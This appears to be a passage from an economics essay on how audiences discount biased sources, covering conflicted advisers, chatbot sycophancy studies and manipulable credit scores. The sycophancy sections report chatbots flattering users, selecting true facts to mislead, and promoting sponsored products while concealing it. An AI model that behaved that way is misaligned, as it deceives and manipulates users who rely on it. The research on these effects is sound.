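The experiment shows how clients combine advice, but its adviser was a fixed rule. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, studied human advisers who could not avoid a conflict of interest, using the dot-estimating task from their earlier work. Advisers who knew that the advisee would also hear from an unbiased second adviser recommended estimates that were 173 too high on average, compared with 105 for those who had no second adviser or didn't know of one. In another experiment, advisers exaggerated about as much when the advisee could buy a second opinion for $2 as when she was certain to get one.

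The second opinion still helped. In the first experiment, 48 percent of advisees with two advisers came within 10 dots of the right number, compared with 29 percent of those with one.

Sah and Loewenstein doubt that the advisers were trying to offset the second opinion. Advisers who knew about it admitted to caring more about their own pay, which suggests that they felt less responsible for the advisee. In a third experiment, advisees could buy a second opinion whose quality and price varied.

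| Second opinion available | Average exaggeration, in dots |
|---|---|
| Expert, 50 cents | 70 |
| Expert, $3 | 115 |
| Poorly informed, 50 cents | 142 |
| Poorly informed, $3 | 157 |

Advisers exaggerated least when an expert second opinion was cheap. Sah and Loewenstein argue that offsetting would have produced the most exaggeration there, because a cheap expert opinion is the one most likely to change the advisee's mind. The model weakens this argument, because offsetting is nearly useless once a client trusts the second source far more than the adviser, and advisees who bought the cheap expert opinion gave the first adviser's advice almost no weight. But the model also predicts less exaggeration when a high price makes consultation unlikely. Advisers instead tended to exaggerate more at the higher price, though that difference could be due to chance. Fear of exposure explains the whole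 pattern more simply.

If that is right, an AI assistant's effect on a conflicted adviser depends on how good he thinks it is. One he respects should make him more honest, while one he looks down on, as Spassova's advisers did, may make him less honest. Hope of further business also helps keep him honest. In a fourth experiment, a second opinion raised exaggeration from 46 to 70 dots when there was only one round, but made no significant difference when advisees could choose whether to come back.

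Chen and colleagues tested how doctors reacted to a real chatbot at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. They offered it before the appointment to a random half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors. Its advice leaned predictably toward tests and away from drugs. It attached a caution to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics and 91 percent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Doctors who wanted to offset this would have pushed drugs harder and tests less.

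The doctors' decisions moved the other way. Only 17 percent of the patients offered the chatbot used it, yet among all patients offered it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and the share sent for tests rose by 2.7 points, from 23 percent. The changes were largest among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

A doctor who could not tell which patients had used the chatbot might have shifted his advice to all of them. Chen and colleagues checked for this among doctors who saw some chatbot users. They compared these doctors' patients who had no access to the chatbot with the patients of doctors who saw no users, and found no difference in treatment. This is weak evidence against the model because patients had used the chatbot before only about 9 percent of online-booked visits to the doctors who saw users. With the weights in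 the example, a 9 percent chance that a patient has used the chatbot justifies a shift of less than 1 point when adviser and assistant disagree by 20. Doctors might react more if most of their patients came with a chatbot's advice.

### Clients who see through the shift

The model assumes that the client treats the adviser's recommendation as an honest estimate and never asks why it is 106. The experiment did not test this assumption, because nobody told participants about the offsetting rule, and in those rounds they learned the true outcomes only after every fourth forecast.

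A client who knows the formula and has asked the assistant can work back from 106 to the adviser's target of 100. A client who hasn't asked can't, because an adviser whose target was 103 would also recommend 106 if the assistant agreed with him. If the adviser wants only the truth and the client knows it, he has no reason to shift, since her best choice is to adopt his estimate. If he is biased, the target she recovers is what he wants, which may be far from the truth. He would also expect her to undo the shift, so the escalating exaggeration and discounting would begin again.

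When lying carries no penalty and the client reasons about the adviser's motives, only coarse statements are credible, and a second source can make them even coarser. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example in which the truth is equally likely to be 0, ½ or 1 and the adviser wants the client's action to be a third higher than the truth. Without other information, he can credibly say whether the truth is 0. If the truth is 0 and he claims it isn't, she will act on ¾, which is further from his target of ⅓ than 0 is.

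Now suppose that the client also has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time and never mistakes 0 for 1. If the truth is 0 and the adviser says that it is higher, her evidence leads her to act on ½ or 0.65 instead of ¾. Both are closer than 0 to the ⅓ he wants, so he lies, and she can no longer believe him. The second source therefore makes her worse off, because her average squared error rises from 0.042 with his advice alone to 0.071 with her evidence alone.

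Moreno de Barreda proves that, for any bias, communication ends once the client's private evidence is accurate enough. This may not hurt the client. With a bias of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adviser tells her nothing once the typical error in her own evidence falls below about 0.09, but evidence that accurate leaves her with a mean squared error of at most 0.008, half of what she would have with his advice alone. She is at risk when her evidence is good enough to make lying safe for the adviser but too poor to replace his advice.

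Lai (2014), in *Expert advice for amateurs*, studies a client who can tell only whether the truth is above or below some threshold. The client responds less to the adviser, his advice becomes more biased, and some clients are worse off. In Lai's examples with a moderately biased adviser, however, this information helps clients on average, so the harm depends on what kind of evidence the client has.

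Both models assume that the client's own evidence has no slant, but a chatbot's answers may have their own slant, as the hospital's did. Moreno de Barreda shows that when a second source does harm, the client would gain by committing not to consult it. That commitment is hard to keep, because once the adviser has spoken, the client always does better by consulting the source.

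## Flattering chatbots and users who know they flatter

Chatbots often lean towards what the user already seems to think, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. They can do this by praising the user, agreeing, or choosing arguments that favour the user's side. A chatbot's bias therefore changes direction with the user, whereas an analyst's is the same for every reader. For example, a user inclined to buy an investment gets more reasons to buy it than a user inclined to wait.

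The bias comes from training chatbots to give replies that people rate highly. People tend to rate agreement highly, as Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. This training doesn't require any reasoning about how much the user will discount the praise. The professor wrote 90 because she expected the committee to take off 20, but a chatbot may flatter a user who believes every word as much as one who believes none.

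The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models were more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain, and when the user wrote "I believe" rather than attributing the same belief to someone else. A user can therefore probably get a less slanted answer by keeping her own view out of the question. This would not help her with a stock analyst, whose bias does not depend on her opinions.

### Users who leaned in opposite directions

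Many people fear that sycophantic advice pushes users further the way they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions from earlier economics experiments, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how much tax somebody owed. Each participant faced ten of the decisions and first stated which way they leaned. They then made about a third of their choices alone, a third after a three-minute conversation with a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, and a third after talking to a version told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

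The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and about 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. When participants decided alone, the two groups were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, where a standard deviation measures how much people's unaided decisions vary. After the conversation, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth, and both groups had moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, although the estimates for single decisions were imprecise.

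In the more flattering version, 77 percent of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and nearly all of the effect disappeared. The gap between the groups was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. Flattery therefore influenced people. Heavy flattery did not backfire by making them suspicious of their own view, since that would have brought the groups closer together.

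Conlon and Schwardmann also described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what the ordinary chatbot would do. Of these, 82 percent expected it to drive the two groups apart, and only 10 percent expected them to converge as much as they did. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have made the researchers more pessimistic.

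The groups most likely converged because the chatbot told people things they didn't know. In decisions with a correct answer, participants' errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after the ordinary conversation. The groups also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts.

### Subtracting the flattery that users expect

The useful information in the chatbot's answers explains why people changed their views, but not why the slant did so little harm. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model in which users subtract the flattery they expect. Suppose two users estimate the same quantity, one at 40 and the other at 80, and the chatbot has evidence that points to 60. It shifts its report 5 points towards each user's estimate, so it reports 55 to the first and 65 to the second. If both users expect this, they undo the shift and recover 60. If each then gives the evidence the same weight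 as their own first estimate, they end up at 50 and 70, which halves the gap between them.

The table shows what happens when the flattery and their expectations differ.

| Actual flattery | Flattery they expect | User who began at 40 | User who began at 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 15 |
| 12 | 5 | 46.5 | 63.5 | 17 |
| 15 | 5 | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

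In general, the gap changes by

w × (2(f − e) − g),

where f is the actual flattery, e is the flattery users expect, g is the initial gap, and w is the weight users give the chatbot. Only the unexpected part of the flattery, f − e, moves anyone. It drives users apart only if it exceeds half of the gap between them. An ordinary chatbot flatters about as much as people are used to, so they converge. The more flattering version exceeded their expectations, and the convergence faded.

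If flattery varies from one chatbot to another, users also have reason to give less weight to what any chatbot says, just as investors gave earnings reports less weight when they didn't know managers' incentives. But the chatbot in this model balances a preference for agreeing against an aversion to misrepresenting its evidence, and users' discounting changes neither. It therefore flatters the same amount however much users discount what it says, and the escalation doesn't occur.

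In the last row of the table, users who overcorrect end up in complete agreement, but the one who was right at 60 has moved away from the truth. Convergence alone therefore can't show that people discounted correctly. The smaller errors in decisions with a correct answer are better evidence that the chatbot helped.

Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants how much flattery they expected, so the evidence for discounting is indirect. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, which fits the idea that users learn from experience how much flattery to discount. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have converged more because they gave the chatbot more weight, even if they discounted no better than anyone else.

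### A perfect reasoner who is still misled

Chandra and colleagues reach a more worrying result by simulating conversations between a chatbot and an ideally rational user. The user starts out undecided about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion on it, tending to pick the one she currently finds more likely. The chatbot then sees two new facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. In some rounds it flatters her by reporting whichever fact, real or invented, best supports the opinion she just voiced. In the others it reports one of the two real facts at random.

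The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each rate of flattery and counted those in which the user at some point became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. A naive user, who believes that the chatbot is impartial, almost never becomes that sure if it really is impartial, but does so half the time if it always flatters. Each reply shapes her next opinion, which shapes the next reply, so an early mistake can reinforce itself.

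An informed user knows how the chatbot chooses its flattering replies, but not how often it flatters. She estimates that rate during the conversation while also judging whether the claim is true. She becomes sure of a false claim much less often than the naive user does. But when the chatbot flatters in 10 to 50 percent of rounds, she still does so significantly more often than she would with an impartial chatbot. At rates of 60 percent and above, the flattery is so obvious that she stops trusting the replies, and the risk falls.

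Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that can report only true facts but still chooses which to mention. This restriction partly protects the naive user. The informed user does worse with this chatbot than with one that invents facts, probably because a biased selection of truths is harder to detect.

Suppose that, in a single round, a chatbot always flatters but reports only true facts, and the user has just voiced the falsehood. The chatbot can support her unless both facts point to the truth, so it supports her 64 percent of the time. If her opinion were correct, it would support her 84 percent of the time. To discount correctly, she should therefore raise the odds of her opinion by a factor of 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, when the chatbot supports her. She should lower them by a factor of 2.25 when it contradicts her, because it does so only when neither fact supports her opinion.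 A naive user applies a factor of 1.5 in both cases. On average, a naive user who keeps voicing the falsehood grows more confident in it, while a user who applies the correct factors moves towards the truth.

Real users do not seem to give extra weight to disagreement from a flattering chatbot. In the conversations Conlon and Schwardmann studied, supporting and opposing considerations were associated with about equally large shifts in people's decisions, and if anything the shifts were larger for supporting ones. These are correlations, but they suggest that people discount all of a chatbot's replies for flattery without noticing which ones deserve extra attention.

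### Why both results can hold

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the average user, whereas Chandra and colleagues counted the rare conversations that left a user 99 percent sure of a falsehood. Among ideal reasoners, the rate of such conversations has a limit, because an informed user who is 99 percent sure of something should be wrong no more than 1 percent of the time. If a claim is true, she can therefore become 99 percent sure that it is false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the flattery rates she considers possible. Flattery can raise her risk within that limit even while most informed users learn something true, particularly when the chatbot flatters only occasionally.

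Even a small risk matters when many people use chatbots. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who pointed out that 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

The settings also differ. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants exchanged about nine messages with the chatbot, which left little time for a mistake to build on itself, while the simulated conversations lasted 100 rounds. Flattery does more harm when there is little information to outweigh it, and the simulated chatbot had only weak evidence to offer, while a real one can often give the right answer to questions such as how much tax somebody owes.

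Some real cases resemble the simulated disasters. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. He eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages. The study included only people who reported harm and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show how common such cases are or how much flattery contributed to them.

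### A warning that made people less accurate

People can also be too suspicious of a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the economists' consensus as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

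Before the conversation, some Democrats read that ChatGPT's training data leaned right, and some Republicans read that it leaned left. The strongest version of this message added facts about the political donations of OpenAI's head, as well as a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

Participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, after the strongest warning. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 percent abandoned it without a warning and 22 percent did after the strongest one. Participants who saw this warning wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest in the conversation.

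The warnings led people to overcorrect. Democrats and Republicans discounted the same chatbot for opposite slants, although it was instructed to argue for the economists' consensus regardless of which party that favored. Like the committee that took 20 points off an honest letter, they corrected for a slant that wasn't there. Some caution was reasonable, because the chatbot was choosing its arguments to persuade. But if the economists are right, the extra discounting left people further from the truth.

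The direction of the alleged bias seems to have mattered. Another group read only that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to keep them balanced. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that this general warning had no detectable effect on persuasion. Unlike the partisan warnings, it did not indicate which way readers should adjust.

### Warnings that leave the influence in place

Warnings about flattery have had less effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships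 and well-being, and others saw only a notice that the chatbot was an AI.

Both flattery warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it again, but neither made them significantly less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. The notice that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect.

All of these effects were small, so the contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than it looks. The warnings reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and people's certainty of being right by about 0.08, though the data are compatible with a reduction in certainty of up to 0.2. The experiment also had no group that talked to an unflattering chatbot, so it can't show how much the flattery influenced people in the first place. An earlier experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) included a chatbot designed not to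 flatter, and according to Conlon and Schwardmann, flattery reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored titles near the top, 22 percent of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61 percent did. When the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 56 percent still chose one, a difference that could be due to chance. Ignoring the label was not necessarily a mistake, because the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. But about 5 percent of participants who talked to a promoting chatbot gave up their book for a dollar once they learned how the experiment worked, and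 the share was as large among those who had seen the labels.

In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that participants' opinions moved towards the slant of the autocomplete suggestions they saw while writing. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. He also describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised players in a guessing game. Players who knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance still rated themselves more highly than players who received neutral feedback.

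Warnings worked better in three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants classified images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. People who learned that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed its bad advice less than people who learned that it was right 80 percent of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and biases also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But people who received the AI's advice and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

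Two differences may explain these results. In the tissue task, people could check the advice by looking at the picture, but they can't easily check whether they were right in a quarrel with a friend. What people want to hear probably matters too. The political warning gave participants a reason to dismiss a chatbot that told them they were wrong, while following the flattery warning meant doubting one that told them they were right. If people use warnings mainly to resist unwelcome messages, they will overcorrect for a chatbot that contradicts them and undercorrect for one that flatters them. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments gave the same warning for welcome and unwelcome messages.

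Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another explanation: warnings change what people think of the chatbot, while flattery works by making people feel understood. The warnings they tested did not reduce that feeling.

### Whether chatbots will learn to offset the discount

Flattery could begin to escalate even if no chatbot reasons about its users. Suppose people learn to dismiss mild praise and give high ratings only to stronger praise. Training on those ratings would then strengthen the praise, just as if the chatbot had anticipated their reaction.

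There is little sign of this so far. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024. Nearly three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the more flattering version. The comparison may miss some change because it covered only first replies. About 27 percent of these raised no considerations on either side, and the researchers counted them as perfectly balanced.

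Users did not prefer the more flattering chatbot either. After each conversation, participants said whether they would like the same chatbot again, and for a few of them the answer decided which one they got. About two thirds wanted the ordinary version again. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering version, which participants also rated slightly less useful and enjoyable. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer sycophantic chatbots to ones that push back. Both findings can be true if people like some agreement but already get as much as they want. In that case, a company that trained its chatbot to bring users back would have no reason to make it more flattering.

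A company that earns money from steering users has a stronger motive. Language models instructed to maximise their own payoff added their bias only once, whereas human advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Salvi and colleagues found that instructing models to hide the promotion made it harder to notice but also less effective. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61 to 41 percent, and accuracy in identifying the promoted titles fell from 18 to under 10 percent. These models had no chance to learn from users' reactions. A model trained on sales might find a better balance between influence and concealment.

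The simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest how such a model might adapt. If it flattered more often, an informed user would eventually notice. Selecting which true facts to present would be harder to detect, and a user who checked every statement would find no errors.

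## Scores that people can manipulate

Most of the audiences described so far decided how much to trust a report after it arrived. A lender, a search engine or a test designer can decide beforehand, by writing a rule that turns people's data into decisions and then keeping to it. The sources are the people who supply the data, and they want a better decision than the facts support. Borrowers open or close accounts to raise their credit scores, website owners fill pages with popular search terms, and students practise for the test instead of learning the subject. An audience can gain by committing in advance to discount the data, just as the prosecutor gained by committing to a procedure before he knew the facts.

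### Choosing the weight in advance

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) compares a designer who keeps re-estimating the best weight with one who commits to a fixed weight. Suppose a lender wants to match each applicant's credit limit to their quality as a borrower. It sees a figure that combines this quality with whatever the applicant has added to look better, and it gives the figure a response weight of w. Applicants differ in how strongly they respond to incentives, and each adds w times their own responsiveness. Quality has a variance of 1, responsiveness has a variance of 4, and the two are unrelated. This is the earnings example in which investors did not know managers' motives, with applicants in place of managers.

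The lender can subtract the average amount that applicants add, so only the differences between applicants cause errors. A weight below 1 makes the limit respond too little to quality, which adds (1 − w)² to the mean squared error. Manipulation adds 4w⁴. The weight counts twice here, because a higher w leads applicants to add more and also passes on more of what they add. The total error is

(1 − w)² + 4w⁴.

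A lender that estimates the weight from data collected before it had a rule finds no manipulation and chooses a weight of 1. Its error is then 4, but it would have been 1 if the lender had ignored the data and given everyone the same limit. If the lender keeps re-estimating, the weight eventually gets close to 0.5, as it did for the investors. Frankel and Kartik call 0.5 a fixed point because it is the best weight for the data it produces. The error at that weight is 0.50, compared with about 0.46 for a lender that commits to a weight of about 0.42.

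| Weight | Variance of manipulation | Error with the best use of the data | Extra error from using another weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.490 | 0.001 | 0.491 |
| 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.5 fits the data best, so a small change in either direction adds little error. Moving to 0.49 adds only about 0.001. But applicants manipulate less as soon as the weight falls, and the better data reduce the error by about 0.010. Each further cut adds more error than the one before, because the weight moves further from the value that best fits the data. At 0.42, another cut would add as much error as the better data would remove.

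The lender that commits to a weight of 0.42 overcorrects on purpose, since data with so little manipulation would justify a weight of 0.59. The adviser exaggerated more when his listener overcorrected because he had a target to reach. Applicants have no target, so a lower weight only reduces what they can gain from manipulation.

Frankel and Kartik show that when quality and responsiveness are unrelated, the best overcorrection is moderate, with a committed weight never less than about 79 percent of the fixed point. In the example, the gain is also modest, at about 8 percent of the error. The gain can be much larger when the worst cases are also the most responsive, as could happen if the sellers who cut corners on their products are the ones who buy fake reviews. In an extreme case, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the data, while a committed weight produces almost no error.

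### Stakes and differences in gaming ability

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ both in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. As the stakes rise, or as manipulation becomes easier, people's behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. A test that decides university places therefore reveals more about who had coaching, and less about who knows the subject, than the same test taken for practice.

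They also find that showing people's behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. Suppose a second lender of the same size starts using the same data. Each point an applicant adds now raises two credit limits, so applicants add more. The fixed-point weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.34, and the first lender's error rises from 0.50 to about 0.66.

Competing lenders cannot easily fix this. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to its rivals, as would a college that underused test scores. They treat the fixed point as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and the lower weight as something a government might impose.

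Making a measure harder to game can also lead people to game it more in such a market, according to Gans and Kominers in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and the measure also picks up something unrelated to quality that has a variance of 4 and that everyone can increase with effort. The market gives the measure a weight of 0.2, so a unit of effort earns 0.2. If a reform halves the influence of the gameable part, that part's variance in the measure falls to 1 and the market's weight rises to 0.5. A unit of effort now moves the measure half as far but earns 0.25, so people game more. Gans and Kominers find that this can happen when scores set prices, such as wages or interest rates, but not when they rank people for a fixed number of places.

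Sometimes the designer wants to measure gaming ability. An employer, for example, may value the persistence it takes to drill for a test. In a case like the lender's, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the designer wants to measure, the best weight is above the fixed point instead of below it. A government that wants to limit the effort people waste on manipulation should reduce the weight further than accuracy alone requires.

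### A scoring experiment in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that works in a similar way and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid people according to characteristics it guessed from their phone use, such as income.

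In some weeks participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others the app paid them for a single behaviour chosen at random, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly as the number of people called during working hours. People's responses also differed most for the behaviours that were easiest to change, and in Frankel and Kartik's model such differences make the data less informative. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

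The researchers then wrote two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours. The standard rule had the weights that best fitted people's natural behaviour. The adjusted rule had the weights that should work best once people had responded to them. This extends Frankel and Kartik's committed weight to several measures. For income, the two rules were as follows.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost of changing it | Standard weight, cents | Adjusted weight, cents |
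|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.48 | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Texts sent | 0.04 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | 0.04 | +0.07 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.06 | 0 | −0.12 |

The adjustment barely changed the weight on calls, which are hard to fake, but it cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters.

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people who used their phones like a high earner, or like someone with one of seven other characteristics, including high intelligence. The researchers assigned the rules at random and randomly chose which participants saw the rule, along with a calculator that showed what each change in behaviour would earn. They measured error as the typical gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid if it had known the person's true characteristic.

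| Average over all characteristics | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody manipulated | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Error when participants did not see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Error when participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23 percent. Switching to the adjusted rule at the time of disclosure limited the increase to 9 percent. The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance across all the characteristics together, but it could be for income alone.

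The experiment is good evidence that a designer can predict manipulation and allow for it. It is weaker evidence for committing to a weight below the fixed point, because the researchers tested the adjusted rule against one that made no allowance for manipulation, not against one they had re-estimated until it settled. They made that second comparison only in simulations. After about four rounds of re-estimation, the standard rule was nearly as accurate as the adjusted one, but further rounds made it worse again, and for intelligence it ended up less accurate than before any re-estimation.

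The model also overestimated the harm from disclosure. It predicted that the standard rule's error would rise to $7.78, but the researchers observed an error of $4.64. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the differences in income, so neither rule was nearly accurate enough to identify individual high earners.

Few lenders will pay more than a thousand people to reveal how they cheat, so the researchers looked for cheaper methods. They asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was 0.30, compared with 0.75 in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, so such guesses are a rough guide at best. They may still help predict income. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* reports that the predicted error for income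 under disclosure was $3.88 with the standard rule, $3.64 with a rule that used the guesses and $3.59 with one that used the measured costs. The guesses brought no improvement for intelligence.

In the appendix, the researchers also test whether the method would work if the lender saw each person only once, as when people apply for a single loan. They used one randomly chosen week per person and, averaging over many draws, recovered almost the same costs for each behaviour. Their estimate of how much technical skill helps people manipulate varied widely from one draw to the next.

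### Dropping data and keeping rules secret

Designers more often respond to manipulation by discarding the measure or hiding the rule. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes an example of discarding a measure in American credit scoring. For a fee, "credit repair" companies add an applicant's name to a stranger's old, well-kept account to improve the applicant's record. A score developer can protect itself by leaving such accounts out of its model. This does not measurably change overall accuracy, but it significantly reduces accuracy for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. Google similarly stopped using the keywords attached to web pages after site owners stuffed them with irrelevant terms.

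Discarding a measure means giving it a weight of 0. This makes sense when the measure reflects almost nothing but manipulation, as the keywords probably did, but in the lender's example it doubles the error compared with a weight of 0.5.

Keeping the rule secret worked fairly well in the Kenyan experiment. Participants who knew only that the app sought high earners often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Across all the rules, the average change was in the rewarded direction for 39 percent of behaviours when the rule was secret and 75 percent when it was visible. But the experiment gave people little time or reason to work out the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a man who spent months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) cites research on Uber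 drivers who worked together online to find loopholes in the company's system, which Uber kept updating in response.

The same article points out that people can game a rule only through traits they can change easily enough to affect the outcome. There is therefore little reason to hide the parts that depend on traits people can't easily change, such as the length of a credit history.

### Problems with a committed weight

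A lender that has committed to a weight of 0.42 will be tempted to abandon it. Once applicants have adjusted to that weight, the best weight for their data is 0.59, and switching to it would reduce the lender's error from 0.46 to 0.41. But when applicants notice and manipulate more, the error rises to 0.65. If the lender then re-estimates the weight, it returns to about 0.42, gets good data again, and is tempted to raise the weight again. Without a real commitment, the lender could alternate between the two weights for many rounds. Publishing the rule should help, because applicants can then see any change.

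The lender also needs a good estimate of how much people's responsiveness varies. In the example, a lender that believes the variance is 1 instead of 4 will commit to a weight of 0.59 and have an error of 0.65. One that believes it is 16 will commit to 0.28 and have an error of 0.54. Both would do better at the fixed point, where the error is 0.50 and which a lender can find without knowing anything about manipulation. A lender that has to guess should lean towards the lower weight, because overestimating the variance by a given factor adds less error than underestimating it by the same factor.

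Committing to a lower weight can also be unfair to people who don't manipulate their scores. Suppose applicants' responsiveness averages 2. The lender subtracts the average manipulation from everyone, including those who added nothing. The table compares applicants who never manipulate with those whose responsiveness is 4. A limit of zero corresponds to an applicant of average quality, and a fair limit would equal the applicant's quality.

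| Applicant | True quality | Limit at a weight of 0.5 | Limit at a weight of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, never manipulates | 0 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| Average, manipulates heavily | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Very good, never manipulates | 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Very good, manipulates heavily | 2 | 1.50 | 1.19 |

Most honest applicants are better off with the lower weight, because the lender deducts less from everyone and the advantage of manipulators over equally good honest applicants falls from 1 to 0.71. But the lower weight hurts the very best honest applicants, whose good records now count for less. Whichever weight the lender chooses, a very good honest applicant gets a limit far below the 2 they deserve, much as the honest referee's student lost out to students with inflated letters.

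### Readers who cannot commit

Someone choosing a restaurant from online reviews is one reader among thousands. No owner will buy fewer fake reviews because she trusts reviews less, so she should use the weight that best fits the reviews as they are. If a large platform has committed to a low weight in its own rankings, copying that weight would make her estimates worse. She should trust the reviews more than the platform does, just as the best weight on the lender's data was 0.59 when the lender was using 0.42.

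She can still choose evidence that is harder to manipulate. In Kenya, calls were harder to fake than texts, and a restaurant's long record is probably harder to fake than last month's ratings. People are also less likely to manipulate evidence that few people use than a score that everyone watches.

A manager who hires for the same job every year is closer to the lender's position. She can announce that a test will count for a fifth of the decision, and applicants will have less reason to pay for coaching. The announcement works only if she keeps to that weight even in years when the scores look unusually reliable.
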